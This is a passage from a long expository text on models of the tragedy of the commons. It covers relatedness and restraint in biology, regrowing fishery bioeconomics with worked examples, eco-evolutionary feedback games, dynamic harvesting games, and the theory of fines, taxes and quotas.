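If relatedness r is 0.5 and everyone in a population has a competitiveness of 0.5, everyone's fitness is 0.5. An individual with a competitiveness of 0.6 lives, on average, in a group with a mean of 0.55, so its fitness is 0.6/0.55 × 0.45, or 0.49. An individual with 0.4 lives, on average, in a group with a mean of 0.45 and also has a fitness of 0.49, so neither spreads. Without relatedness, the individual with 0.6 would live in a group with a mean of 0.5, so its fitness would be 0.6 and competition would escalate.

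At the stable value, fitness equals r, so a group gets the fraction r of what it could produce without internal competition. Extraction reaches its maximum, and output falls to zero, only when r = 0. A small group of unrelated members does not reach that point, because each member is part of its own group's average. *Diminishing returns in social evolution* (Foster, 2004) gives r = 1/n for n unrelated members, so a group of nine would settle at a competitiveness of 0.89 and keep a ninth of the possible output. This is also the Nash equilibrium for this payoff. Relatedness does fall to zero when the whole population is a single group. Everyone then has the same group average, so that average cannot vary with an individual's behaviour, and extraction rises to the zero-profit level, as it does among fishers who copy one another on one ground.

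### Kinship and its limits

Kinship is the most common reason for members of a group to resemble each other, though Frank stresses that r measures likeness in behaviour and need not come from shared ancestry. For nine full siblings, r is 0.56, counting each member's own contribution to the group average, and they would keep 56% of the possible output. Nine first cousins would keep 22%, only twice as much as nine strangers. Close kinship greatly reduces overuse, but some remains unless the members are clones. Kinship is not a general remedy for overuse of human commons, because the users of a fishery or a forest are seldom so closely related.

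Frank's main addition to this familiar result is the future benefit of restraint. Restraint now makes a growing colony larger later, and larger colonies are more likely to survive until they send out migrants. If γ measures this survival benefit, the stable ratio of cooperation to competition changes from r : (1 − r) to r(1 + γ) : (1 − r). For r = 1/9 and no survival benefit, cooperation is 0.11. With γ = 8, which in Frank's model can occur early in a colony that grows for ten generations, it is 0.53. Members of weakly related groups can therefore show considerable restraint when they depend on each other for long enough. But even a large γ has no effect at r = 0, and the survival benefit disappears once the colony reaches its full size.

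The model assumes that selection favours whatever contributes most to the population's future, but Frank cautions that a greedy mutant can arise within a long-lived colony and spread quickly even though the group it ruins will leave few descendants. The caution applies especially to large colonies of microbes.

Where relatedness is low, selection may instead favour a trait that shifts part of the damage from the group back to whoever caused it, as herders do when they divide up some of a pasture. Dionisio and Gordo modelled such a trait in *Controlling excludability in the evolution of cooperation* (2007). If the trait reduces its bearer's fitness by a fraction c, it can spread when relatedness, r, is below 1 − c. For example, a trait that reduces fitness by 20% can spread in groups with a relatedness below 0.8. In more closely related groups, self-restraint already prevents so much of the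 damage that the trait's benefit does not make up for the lost fitness.

### Limited movement

Offspring that stay close to their parents have relatives as neighbours. Limited movement thus raises relatedness (r) without requiring organisms to recognise kin, which makes it an attractive explanation for restraint in simple organisms. But relatives that stay close together also compete with one another for space.

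Suppose that each patch of ground has a fixed number of places for the next generation, however much its occupants produce. A patch of restrained individuals then gains nothing from its higher output. The factor 1 − x̄ drops out of Frank's formula, fitness is just x/x̄, and greater competitiveness pays for any r below 1. In general, let a be the share of competition that takes place within the patch, while the rest is against the whole population, whose usual competitiveness is z. Fitness becomes

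w = (x/x̄) × (1 − x̄) / [a(1 − x̄) + (1 − a)(1 − z)],

and the same steps as before give a stable value of

z = (1 − r)/(1 − ar).

For r = 0.5, competitiveness is 0.5 when all competition is with the wider population, 0.67 when half of it is local, and 1 when all of it is local. The local share of competition, a, plays the same role as the weight of neighbours among Ireland's firms. In both cases, a group's success helps a strategy spread only if that success matters outside the group.

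Rankin and colleagues state that the condition for restraint is that individuals interact locally with close relatives but compete for resources with the whole population. An organism that grows in clumps and then scatters its offspring widely can meet this condition, but one that simply moves little may not. Foster lists limited movement among the things that bring cooperators together, but refers readers to West and colleagues (2002) for the opposing argument. Because of this objection, high relatedness among neighbours is not enough to predict restraint, though limited movement may still help in some cases, and biologists have tested this in microbes.

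### Diminishing returns

Frank's formula assumes that twice as much competitiveness brings twice the share, and that each additional unit does the same harm to the group. Foster replaced the two straight lines with curves:

w = f(x)/f(x̄) × g(x̄),

where f describes what an individual gets out of competing and g what the group produces. The steepness of a straight line turns out not to matter. Foster compares two hypothetical species of meerkat, in one of which competition over breeding does twice as much harm to the colony. Its members compete half as much, and the colony loses the same fraction of its potential as in the other species. What matters is whether the lines bend.

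When returns to the individual diminish, competing intensely gains little. Foster based one such curve on vampire bat data, f(x) = 1 − (1 − x)³, on which a bat that keeps half of its blood meal retains 88% of the benefit. With this curve, nine unrelated users would keep 34% of their group's possible output, compared with 11% without diminishing returns.

Returns to the group can also diminish, so that if everyone shows half of full restraint, the group gets most of the benefit. Individuals then compete slightly harder, but the group does better because moderate competition does little damage. If g(x̄) = 1 − x̄³, nine unrelated users settle at a competitiveness of 0.90 rather than 0.89, and the group keeps 27% of its possible output. Comparing groups only by how hard their members compete would therefore wrongly suggest that this group does worse.

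Foster combined both effects for the bats. About 18% of them fail to feed on a given night, and roost-mates that have fed give them blood. The model predicts that sharing comes close to its best possible level once relatedness exceeds about 0.05, and relatedness in real roosts averages between 0.08 and 0.1. This is a strong result from a simple model, which assumes among other things that fed bats do not choose whom to help. Because blood sharing involves giving to others, it supports the mathematics better than it supports any claim about overused resources.

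Foster concluded that the tragedy will often be minor. That depends on how common diminishing returns are, because under the same mathematics accelerating returns make the tragedy worse. He gives many plausible examples of diminishing returns, such as enzymes that stop speeding up growth once cells run short of something else, but in 2004 he was still proposing how to measure the curves in microbes. With curves like the bats', no amount of curvature helps when r = 0, because even a tiny gain over one's neighbours is then worth any damage to the group.

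Among human users, trade can remove the diminishing returns that restrain individuals. A herder who lives on what his cows give has little use for the milk of a tenth cow, but if he can sell it, it earns as much as the first cow's. The extraction game assumes that an individual's returns do not diminish in this way. Catch per unit of effort does fall in the game, but this lowers the return of all users alike, so it does not restrain an individual as diminishing returns would.

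Foster was free to choose the curve for the group's output. On a pasture or a fishing ground, the curve's shape depends on how fast the grass or fish grow back at each level of use, and beyond a certain level output may drop to zero instead of declining gradually.

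## Models in which the resource changes with use

In the example of the nine fishers, the number of fish stays the same however hard they fish. In a real fishery, fishing shrinks the stock, which regrows when the boats stay away, so effort this year affects what effort will earn next year. A model that includes this can show whether the fish survive. It can also produce outcomes that the one-shot game rules out, such as cycles and underuse.

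### A fishery that regrows

The standard model combines Gordon's economics with a growth equation that the fisheries biologist Milner Schaefer used at about the same time. In the version that Li and colleagues give, the stock B changes at the rate

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − qEB.

K is the carrying capacity, the stock at which an unfished population stops growing, and r is the yearly growth rate when fish are few. Total growth is fastest when the stock is at half the carrying capacity. E is total effort, and q, the catchability, is the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort catches in a year. The catch is qEB, where B is the stock, so it falls as the stock falls even when effort stays the same.

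Take a fishery with a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, a growth rate of 0.4 and a catchability of 0.001. Fish sell for 10 a tonne, and a unit of effort costs 2 a year. At constant effort the stock settles where growth equals catch, which means 0.4 × (1 − B/1,000) = 0.001E, or

B = 1,000 − 2.5E.

| | Effort | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Revenue | Cost | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
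| Greatest rent | 160 | 600 | 96 | 960 | 320 | 640 |
| Greatest catch | 200 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Nine users, Nash level | 288 | 280 | 81 | 806 | 576 | 230 |
| Open access | 320 | 200 | 64 | 640 | 640 | 0 |

The stock that gives the greatest rent is larger than the one that gives the greatest catch, because fish are cheaper to catch when there are many of them. Under open access, boats enter until the rent falls to zero. They then use twice the efficient effort and catch a third less fish than they would at the efficient level. Sethi and Somanathan assume that more effort always brings in more fish, but in this model that is true only up to 200 units of effort.

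Once the stock has settled, a unit of effort earns 0.01B − 2 after costs, which equals 0.025 × (320 − E). This has the same form as 100 − X, so the proportions of the one-shot game carry over as long as users fix their effort permanently. The one-shot game omits the delay before the stock responds to fishing. When 320 units of effort start work in unfished water, they catch fish at a rate of 320 tonnes a year, worth five times the cost of the effort. Profits fall later, as the stock shrinks, so early profits are a poor guide to how many boats the fishery can support.

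Fishing stops being profitable when 10 × 0.001 × B = 2, at a stock B of 200 tonnes. In general, the zero-profit stock is c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of effort, p the price of a tonne and q the catchability. If cheaper engines cut the cost from 2 to 1, open access leaves 100 tonnes, and at a cost of 0.5 it leaves 50. The yearly catch drops from 64 tonnes to 36 and then to 19, and the fishers still earn no rent. Doubling the price or the catchability has the same effect on the stock as halving the cost. The efficient stock falls only from 600 tonnes to 550 and then to 525, so technical progress widens the gap between the stock a group would choose and the stock open access leaves. Li and colleagues note that the stock can collapse when effort costs almost nothing or fish become extremely valuable.

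A sole owner need not choose 600 tonnes either. *Bioeconomic equilibriums*, a teaching page from UiT, the university in Tromsø, gives the rule for an owner who values future income less than present income. He fishes the stock down until the extra yearly rent from leaving one more tonne in the water, divided by his discount rate, equals the rent from selling that tonne now. In this fishery he keeps 523 tonnes at a discount rate of 10% a year and 370 at 40%. A low stock therefore doesn't prove a tragedy of the commons, since an impatient owner with no rivals can also cause it. But he would never go below 200 tonnes, because the fish would then cost more to catch than they sell for.

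### When overuse becomes extinction

In the logistic equation, even a small stock of fish recovers once fishing stops, and open access leaves some fish as long as effort costs something. The tragedy is therefore a component tragedy almost by assumption. Many populations may not recover so easily. Scattered animals can fail to find mates or lose the protection of a shoal or herd, and below some minimum viable stock the population dies out even if nobody harvests it.

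Suppose the minimum viable stock is 150 tonnes. At a cost of 2, boats stop entering when the stock reaches 200 tonnes, and the fish can survive. If cheaper engines alone lower the cost to 1, fishing is still profitable at 150 tonnes, so the boats keep fishing until the stock can no longer recover and the fish go extinct.

A fish stock can collapse even if fishing becomes unprofitable before the stock falls to the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose each tonne of fish grows at a yearly rate of (1 − B/1,000) × (B/1,000 − 0.1), where B is the stock in tonnes. This rate is negative below 100 tonnes and peaks at 20.25% at 550 tonnes. With 200 units of effort, the stock holds at 600 tonnes, and the fishery catches 120 tonnes a year and earns a rent of 800. With 210 units, fishing removes 21% of the stock each year, which is more than it can replace at any size. The decline is slow at first, about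 4 tonnes a year as the stock passes 550, and each unit of effort still earns 3.5 more than it costs, so nobody has a reason to leave. Fishing stops paying at 200 tonnes. If the boats kept fishing, perhaps because their owners had loans to repay, the stock would fall to 100 tonnes about four years later. Whether the fish survive then depends on how fast people leave once fishing is unprofitable.

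The same logic explains evolutionary suicide, in which adaptation drives a population extinct. A mutant that harvests harder has an advantage while it is rare, and the population collapses once the mutant has spread. In the logistic fishery, the advantage of extra effort shrinks to nothing as the stock nears 200 tonnes, so selection for more effort stops while there are still fish. With a minimum viable stock, the advantage is still large when the stock collapses. Extinction through selection usually requires a sudden collapse of this kind, because a gradual decline would remove the advantage first.

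Extinction is also possible in the logistic model if users keep harvesting after it becomes unprofitable. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) compares the resource's growth rate with the rates at which a population's low and high harvesters remove it. If growth is slower than the low rate, the resource disappears whatever the mix of harvesters. If growth is faster than the high rate, the worst outcome is a component tragedy. If growth is between the two, survival depends on the mix. With a growth rate of 0.4, a low rate of 0.16 and a high rate of 0.45, for example, the fish survive if at least 18% of users are low harvesters. In the priced fishery, nobody would harvest at 0.45 for long, because 450 units of effort would be operating at a loss. The case fits organisms that cannot switch to another food better than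 it fits fishing companies.

### Overuse, underuse and a split

In the fishery, every extra tonne is worth the same to whoever catches it. Shibasaki, Tateishi and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating the underuse problem in the tragedy of the commons*, relax this and add benefits that do not come from harvesting, such as clean water or a landscape people enjoy. In the symbols of the fishery, a person who uses the resource with intensity u, between 0 and 1, gets

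p(quB)^w − cu + g(B).

The exponent w sets the shape of the benefit from harvesting, and g(B) is the benefit that everyone gets from the state of the resource. The stock follows the logistic equation and has time to settle at the level that the common intensity u produces. One person then tries another intensity, v. This newcomer does better than the rest, and the new intensity spreads, if

p(v^w − u^w)(qB)^w − c(v − u) > 0.

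The term g(B) has dropped out because one person's behaviour does not noticeably change the stock, so a newcomer gets the same benefits from the landscape as everyone else. These benefits therefore do not affect selection, however large they are.

With linear benefits, w = 1, and the condition shrinks to

(v − u)(pqB − c) > 0.

Heavier use spreads whenever the stock is above c/(pq), and lighter use spreads whenever it is below. The stock therefore reaches the same zero-profit level as before, but through small inherited or copied changes in use instead of boats entering. The exception is a fishery whose users cannot supply enough effort to bring the stock down that far. If everyone working at full intensity supplied 300 units of effort, the stock would be 250 tonnes and each unit would still earn 0.5 above its cost. Selection would then push every user to full intensity, and some rent would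 remain. If full use supplied 360 units, selection would stop at 320.

When w is below 1, each further bit of harvest is worth less to the user, as with Foster's vampire bats. Use may then settle at an intermediate intensity that no alternative can beat, or it may rise to the maximum if effort reduces the payoff only slightly. Shibasaki and colleagues plot a case with w = 0.6 in which full use by everyone would halve the stock. Use settles at an intensity of 0.77, above the 0.45 that would be best for all if only the harvest counted. The tragedy is mild in this case because users still get 83% of the greatest possible payoff.

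Whether 0.77 is too much depends on g. Suppose people care mostly about the landscape. If it is at its best when the stock is at 80% of its unused level, the ideal intensity is 0.4 and the resource is overused. If it is at its best at 55%, as might be true of a meadow that turns to scrub when nobody mows it, the ideal is 0.9 and the resource is underused. Underuse is a real problem. Shibasaki and colleagues cite a review which found that abandoning formerly managed forests reduces biodiversity, and studies of underuse from Japan and several European countries. They suggest that education which raises the value people put on such benefits might bring use closer to the optimum. In their model, however, such education would change only the optimum, because the evolved intensity does not depend on g.

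If w is above 1, benefits accelerate, so someone who harvests a little gets almost nothing while someone who harvests a lot does well. This might happen where the work needs expensive equipment. With w = 2 and one set of costs that Shibasaki and colleagues use, a population that starts with an intensity above 0.18 moves to full use, and one that starts below it stops using the resource. With higher costs, the population stops using the resource wherever it starts.

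Milder acceleration can split a population into heavy and light users, with both types persisting. With w = 1.2 and another set of costs, a population that begins above an intensity of about 0.03 moves towards 0.85. It then splits because, with accelerating benefits, people who use the resource slightly more or slightly less than average do better than those at the average.

Shibasaki and colleagues connect abandonment with two changes seen in rural areas. When people move away, fewer users deplete the stock, and when imports replace local timber or fodder, the harvest is worth less. In the model, both changes make abandonment more likely if benefits accelerate. This result agrees with the usual explanation but does not test it, since nobody has shown that benefits accelerate in the abandoned forests. The model also assumes that the resource grows faster than all users together can remove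 it, so it cannot be used to study extinction.

### Cycles of plenty and depletion

In the model by Weitz and colleagues, users still choose between cooperating and defecting, but their payoffs depend on the state of the environment, n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). In a rich environment the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. In a depleted one, cooperators and defectors swap payoffs, so cooperators earn more. In between, the payoffs are an average of these two cases weighted by n, and cooperators earn (1 − 2n)(1 + x) more than defectors, where x is the share of cooperators. Cooperation therefore spreads when n is below one half, and defection spreads when it is above.

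The environment responds to what users do:

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x)).

Cooperators repair the environment and defectors damage it, and θ is the strength of repair relative to damage. If θ = 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of the users cooperate.

When the environment is depleted and cooperators are few, cooperation has the higher payoff, so cooperators multiply until there are enough of them for the environment to recover. Once it is more than half restored, defection has the higher payoff and spreads, and defectors degrade the environment until cooperation has the advantage again. With these symmetric payoffs, the cycle repeats forever with a constant amplitude that depends only on the starting point. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

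The symmetric payoffs are an odd description of a resource, because two cooperators earn 5 each in a depleted environment and only 3 each in a rich one. In the general model, Weitz and colleagues let all eight payoffs vary and assume that cooperators do better in a rich environment. The cycles can then grow, with the system coming closer to complete depletion each time and staying there longer, or they can shrink until the mix of users and the state of the environment settle at intermediate levels.

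What decides this is easiest to state with terms from Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. They reduce the payoffs to four incentives. In a rich environment, the incentive to lead a rush is what the first user gains by switching to intensive harvesting while all others hold back, and the incentive to follow it is what the last restrained user gains by joining in. In a poor environment, the incentive to lead restraint is what a user gains by cutting back while everyone else harvests intensively, and the incentive to follow restraint is what the last intensive harvester gains by joining the restrained majority. Two of the numerical examples in Weitz and colleagues differ as follows:

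| | Growing cycles | Settles down |
|---|---|---|
| Lead a rush | 0.5 | 3 |
| Follow a rush | 0.25 | 1 |
| Lead restraint | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Follow restraint | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product of the two incentives to follow | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Product of the two incentives to lead | 0.125 | 2.85 |

Cycles grow when the product of the incentives to follow is larger than the product of the incentives to lead. Each shift in behavior then strengthens as people join it, and it overshoots. When the incentives to lead are stronger, a shift starts early and weakens as it spreads. In the second example, the system settles with a third of the users cooperating and the environment at 0.40 of its best state.

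Weitz and colleagues also showed that if nobody gains by being the first to cooperate in a depleted environment, the environment always ends up depleted and all users defect. This happens even if users in a depleted environment would cooperate when most others did. A cooperating majority would restore the environment, but users would then be tempted to defect. Once the environment was depleted again, nobody would cooperate first.

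If users in a poor environment do better by cooperating when others defect, but by defecting when others cooperate, the population settles into a mixture of the two types. The environment recovers only if that mixture contains enough cooperators. In one example θ is 0.2, so more than 83% of users must cooperate for the environment to improve. Payoffs that produce 75% cooperators leave it permanently depleted. A higher payoff for a lone cooperator raises the share to 89%, and the environment begins to recover. As it recovers, defection becomes more attractive, and the system settles at 83% cooperators and an environmental state of only 0.21.

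Escape therefore requires that restraint be rewarded when the resource is in its worst state and no one else shows restraint. Even that is not sufficient, as the growing cycles show. The model's environment can recover from any state short of complete ruin, whereas a real stock with a minimum viable size would not survive many swings that each came closer to zero.

### Leading and following

In the equation that Weitz and colleagues use, the environment has no growth of its own and changes only through what users do. Tilman and colleagues add the logistic regrowth of the fishery, or the steady decay of something like a pollutant. The state n = 0 now means the stock that remains when everybody harvests intensively, and n = 1 the stock when everybody holds back, so a depleted resource is scarce but not gone. The signs of the two incentives to lead give four cases:

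| Leading a rush pays | Leading restraint pays | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Everyone holds back or everyone harvests intensively, depending on the start |
| Yes | Yes | A lasting mix of both types, or cycles |
| No | Yes | Universal restraint is stable; a mix or cycles may exist beside it |
| Yes | No | Universal intensive use is stable; a mix or cycles may exist beside it |

In the first row, the outcome depends on where the group starts. A restrained group with a rich resource stays that way, and a depleted resource stays depleted, because in both cases no one gains by being the first to change strategy. In the last row, a group may still preserve its resource, but only for certain starting points and payoffs.

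The incentives to follow matter most when both incentives to lead are positive. Cycles then occur only if the incentives to follow are also positive, their product exceeds that of the incentives to lead, and the resource responds slowly enough. In a simulation with a decaying resource, Tilman and colleagues set the incentives to lead and follow a rush at 2 and 1, and those to lead and follow restraint at 1 and 3. The system reached a steady state when the environment changed quickly, but cycled indefinitely when it changed about ten times more slowly. When the resource responds slowly, a behaviour remains rewarding after enough people have adopted it, so too many adopt it. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the speed of the environment did not affect the outcome, but Tilman and colleagues show that this holds only when the environment has no dynamics of its own.

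Tilman and colleagues found that a fishery with the ordinary profit function never cycles, although one might expect boats to deplete the stock, give up, and return when the fish do. In the example fishery, each of 20 boats spends either 8 or 18 units of effort. If all choose 8, the stock is 600 tonnes and a unit of effort earns 4. At that stock, a boat that adds 10 units earns 40 more, whether or not the others have already added theirs. If all choose 18, the stock is 100 tonnes and a unit loses 1, so a boat that cuts back by 10 units saves 10, again regardless of what the others do. Because the incentive to switch first equals the incentive to follow, changes in effort neither accelerate nor overshoot. The fishery settles at a mix of 4 restrained boats and 16 intensive ones.

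The tragedy persists in that mix. Total effort is 4 × 8 + 16 × 18 = 320 units, the stock is 200 tonnes, and the rent is zero. In games of this kind, an outcome described as "coexistence of cooperators and defectors" may be no better than open access.

Tilman and colleagues found no cycles when the price of fish fell as the catch grew, because the price affects all boats alike. Cycles appeared when a way of fishing became more efficient as more people practised it and learned from one another, which gives followers an advantage that leaders lack. The same reasoning suggests that competition between grasses and legumes could cycle. Legumes, with the help of bacteria, add nitrogen to the soil, and grasses benefit from it without helping to supply it. Tilman and colleagues expect an established species to spread more easily than a newcomer can invade, which would make following more advantageous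 than leading.

### Users who look ahead

The users in all these models respond to present payoffs. Fishers, however, can foresee that fish left in the water will breed, and economists have studied games in which each user plans ahead and knows that the others do too. They usually look for equilibria in which each user's harvest depends only on the current stock, and each user's plan is a best reply to the others' plans from any stock. Users in such an equilibrium do not base their harvests on what others did in the past, so they do not punish overuse.

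The classic example is David Levhari and Leonard Mirman's "great fish war" (1980). Akao and Sorger (2012) point out that the fish stock in this model settles at a positive level below the best one, even though fishing costs nothing. Suppose the stock left after fishing, as a fraction of its natural size, grows to the square root of that fraction by the next season. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of their catch, and a payoff next season counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff this season. A sole owner keeps the stock at 45% of its natural size, two users keep it at 29%, and nine keep it at 8%.

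Foresight thus does not prevent overuse, but the fish survive, largely because of the model's assumptions. The logarithmic payoff falls without limit as the catch approaches zero, and a stock fished down to 1% of its natural size returns to 10% within a season. *Extinction in common property resource models* (Mitra and Sorger, 2014) solves a model in which extinction can happen. In its equilibrium, the resource survives only if its growth rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of users and how impatient they are.

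Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found that this type of game can also have an equilibrium in which users harvest less than the best amount. Such behaviour can be stable when users plan to harvest heavily as soon as the stock leaves a certain level. Each of them then has reason to keep it there, even if all would prefer to take somewhat more. Dutta and Sundaram also proved that users in every equilibrium of this kind receive less than they could by acting together.

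Gerhard Sorger's *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that there are infinitely many equilibria when the resource is productive enough. All of them eventually lead to overexploitation, but in some of them the stock stays arbitrarily close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. Harvesting at the maximum rate is also an equilibrium if there are enough users. Theory alone does not determine which equilibrium a given group will play.

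*Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) models a commons with so many users that each ignores his own effect on the resource. If the population is small relative to the cost of harvesting, the commons survives without rules or owners, and people harvest it at exactly the rate that is best for them collectively. The tragedy occurs when the population is large relative to that cost.

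A simplified case shows how a harvest can be efficient without anyone trying to make it so. Suppose a forest regrows like the example fishery, by at most 100 tonnes a year, and gathering firewood takes the same labour whatever the state of the forest. Each household gathers 1 tonne a year, because more is not worth the labour. Fifty households take 50 tonnes a year, and the forest settles at 854 tonnes. If one household took less, nobody else would be better off, since the others already gather all the wood they consider worth the labour. Standing wood therefore has no scarcity value, and it makes no difference who owns it. With 101 households, the harvest exceeds the forest's maximum regrowth, and the forest disappears.

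The change between the two regimes is abrupt. Fifty households would also destroy the forest if better axes led each to take 2.5 tonnes, or if a drier climate cut the growth rate to less than half. Dasgupta and colleagues find the same three dangers in their model: population overshoot, cheaper harvesting and a crash in the resource's productivity. They offer the model as a way to interpret the collapse of past societies. It also suggests that a commons may have lasted for centuries only because it had few users with poor tools, so its survival should not be taken as evidence of good management.

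This result depends on how the cost of harvesting changes as the resource becomes scarce. In the fishery, scarce fish are expensive to catch, so every boat raises the others' costs from the start, and open access wastes rent even when the stock is safe. The rising cost also protects the last fish. Where cost does not rise with scarcity, as for animals that gather in dense shoals or at a waterhole, light use may do no harm, but heavy use may cause extinction.

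### One stable outcome or several

The one-shot game has a single equilibrium, and when players choose between two effort levels, neither above the Nash level, defection is the only stable strategy. Adding regrowth alone still gives a single outcome when all units of effort earn the same return and users respond to present profit. That outcome is the stock at which profit is zero, or full use if that comes first. Several outcomes become possible when the advantage of a behaviour depends on how many others have adopted it, when benefits accelerate, when the stock has a minimum viable size, or when users plan ahead. Two groups with the same payoffs may then preserve or ruin the resource depending on where they start.

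Whether real commons meet these conditions is mostly unknown, because the payoffs in these models are assumptions. Weitz and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate each type of behaviour. Tilman and colleagues inferred the signs of the incentives for grasses and legumes from general ecology, not field measurements. Shibasaki and colleagues chose a flexible curve for how non-harvest benefits vary with the amount of a resource because, they say, no empirical measurements of this relationship exist.

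In some models the payoffs represent users' order of preference among actions rather than their harvests. Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025) use such payoffs in *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics*, where they found that users who sometimes misjudge the state of a resource can save it from extinction. They assume that users prefer to hold back when they believe the resource is depleted. In the example fishery, that preference follows from profit only below 200 tonnes, where every unit of effort loses money. Between 200 and 600 tonnes, the stock is already below the efficient size, but harvesting harder still increases a user's profit. The most useful measurement for these models would therefore be what a single user gains or loses by cutting back on a depleted resource while the others carry on.

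## Theory of fines, taxes and quotas set by an authority

On the fishing ground with nine users and a net return of 100 − X per unit of effort, where X is total effort, each fisher earns more by fishing harder when the others hold back. An authority, such as a government or the board of a cooperative, can remove that advantage by penalizing overuse. If it allows each fisher 5 units of effort, total effort is 45, a little below the efficient level of 50, and each fisher earns 5 × 55 = 275.

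A fisher who takes 10 units while the others keep to 5 earns 10 × 50 = 500, a gain of 225. If the authority catches a defector with probability g and fines him S, defecting costs him gS on average. He therefore keeps to the limit only if

gS > the gain from defecting.

If the authority catches one defector in ten, the fine must exceed 2,250, about eight times what a law-abiding fisher earns. If it catches half of them, a fine just above 450 is enough. Li and colleagues conclude that frequent monitoring lets an authority keep its sanctions low.

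The defector could take more than 10 units. With the other eight using 40 between them, his best choice is 30 units, which earn him 900. His gain from defecting is then 625, so the fine must exceed 6,250. A flat fine of 3,000 would deter him from taking 10 units but not from taking 30. A fine that grows with the excess avoids this problem. The first bit of effort over the limit earns 50 per unit and later units earn less, so an expected charge of 50 per excess unit removes the gain at every level. With one defector in ten caught, that means a fine of 500 for each unit over the limit.

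Kareva, Morin and Karev (2018), in *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers*, studied the same problem in a population whose members consume at different rates. A rate of 1 means taking as much as one restores. In one of their cases, where the penalty levels off for heavy users, a population at rate 1 can keep out newcomers who consume up to three times as much, but those who consume more spread. A penalty that grows with the cube of the excess keeps heavy users out but barely punishes mild excess, and consumption in one example settles at about 1.75. They conclude that rewarding restraint is not enough without punishment that rises more than in proportion to the excess. On the fishing ground, by contrast, a proportional fine is sufficient if the rate is high enough.

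A fine too low to deter everyone can still reduce defection. The gain from taking 10 units instead of 5 is 225 when nobody else defects, and it shrinks by 25 for every other defector. With a fine of 900 and one defector in ten caught, the expected fine is 90, so a sixth fisher still gains by defecting but a seventh does not. Total effort stops at 75, and the joint rent is 1,875, compared with 900 at the Nash level. Because the gain from defecting is largest when everyone else complies, the authority needs its heaviest fine to maintain full compliance.

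### Mistaken punishment

Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, used a game between two herders to examine the assumptions behind central control. Each herder earns 10 if both show restraint and nothing if both overgraze. A lone defector earns 11 and leaves the other with −1. A penalty of 2 for defecting reduces the defector's 11 to 9, so each herder does better by showing restraint. Ostrom points out that this works only if the authority knows how many animals the pasture can carry, sees everything the herders do, and punishes every defector and no one else. The game also leaves out the cost of running the authority. On the fishing ground, regulation can add at most 1,600 to the joint rent at the Nash level, so an agency that costs more leaves the users worse off.

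Suppose the authority punishes 70% of defectors but also 30% of cooperators. When the other herder shows restraint, a cooperator now expects 9.4 and a defector 9.6, so the dilemma returns. *The Regulated Common Property*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives the general condition that the fine must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the difference between the two probabilities of punishment. In the herders' game that is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

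In the fishing example, if the authority fines one defector in ten and mistakenly fines one law-abiding fisher in twenty, the fine needed to deter defection rises from 2,250 to 4,500. A fisher who obeys then loses an average of 225 of his 275 to unjust fines and keeps 50, less than the 100 he would earn at the Nash level with no authority. The fines therefore leave fishers worse off unless the authority returns the money. FAO suggests starting with small fines and raising them for repeated offences. With these error rates, a defector is twice as likely as a cooperator to be accused on any one occasion, but eight times as likely to be accused three times in a row. FAO also warns that users who think a penalty unfair will resist it and put less social pressure on rule-breakers.

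### Taxes, quotas and limits on entry

Instead of fining excess effort, the authority can charge t for every unit of effort. A fisher who uses x units then earns x(100 − t − X), and by the same reasoning as in the untaxed game each chooses x = 100 − t − X. Nine fishers together use

X = 0.9 × (100 − t),

which equals 50 when t is 44.4. FAO derives such a tax for fishing boats and explains its size. At the efficient level, one more unit of effort costs the other eight fishers 44.4 between them, and the tax charges exactly that loss to whoever adds it. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou.

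For n users the tax is 50 × (1 − 1/n), so it rises from zero for a sole user to 50 under open access. FAO doubts that the open-access case has much practical use, because a state that cannot control who enters a fishery is unlikely to be able to tax everyone in it. The right tax also depends on how users behave. Fishers who copy the highest earner among them increase effort until profit after tax is zero, so the tax of 44.4 for nine users leaves effort at 55.6 units instead of 50. This loses only 31 of the 2,500 in possible rent.

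The tax restores the rent but moves it to the authority. Each fisher keeps 31, less than the 100 he earned before regulation, and the authority collects 2,222. If it shares this equally, each fisher ends up with 278. Returning the money in proportion to effort would cancel the tax. FAO notes that users with good alternatives may threaten to leave, and a group that needs them to maintain the resource may then have to accept a lower tax and more overuse.

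A quota of 5.56 units per fisher leads to the same total effort as the tax but leaves the rent with the fishers. It is no easier to enforce, because the first bit of effort over the quota is worth 44.4 per unit to a fisher, the same amount he would save by hiding a unit from the tax collector. With either measure, an authority that checks one fisher in ten needs a penalty of 444 per unit to deter cheating. Taxes can also make cheating profitable where it wasn't before. If farmers can tamper with their water meters, a higher price for water makes tampering more profitable.

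Taxes and quotas give different results when users have different costs. Suppose one of the nine fishers has costs that are 10 lower per unit. Under the tax, he fishes 14.6 units and the others 4.6 each, and the joint rent is 2,645. Equal quotas give 2,556 because they limit the lowest-cost fisher as much as everyone else. To do better with quotas, the authority would have to know each fisher's costs or let the fishers sell quotas to one another.

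Quotas and taxes also have different effects when conditions change unexpectedly. If fish become more valuable and the net return rises to 120 − X, the efficient level of effort is 60. The quota still holds effort at 50, while the tax lets it rise to 68. The tax loses slightly less rent than the quota, 64 against 100. But in the earlier fishery with a minimum viable stock, 200 units of effort were safe and 210 led to collapse. FAO prefers quotas where such thresholds exist, because an authority can never be sure how far users will respond to a tax. It considers taxes better in the long run for problems like pollution, since they reward users for finding less harmful methods.

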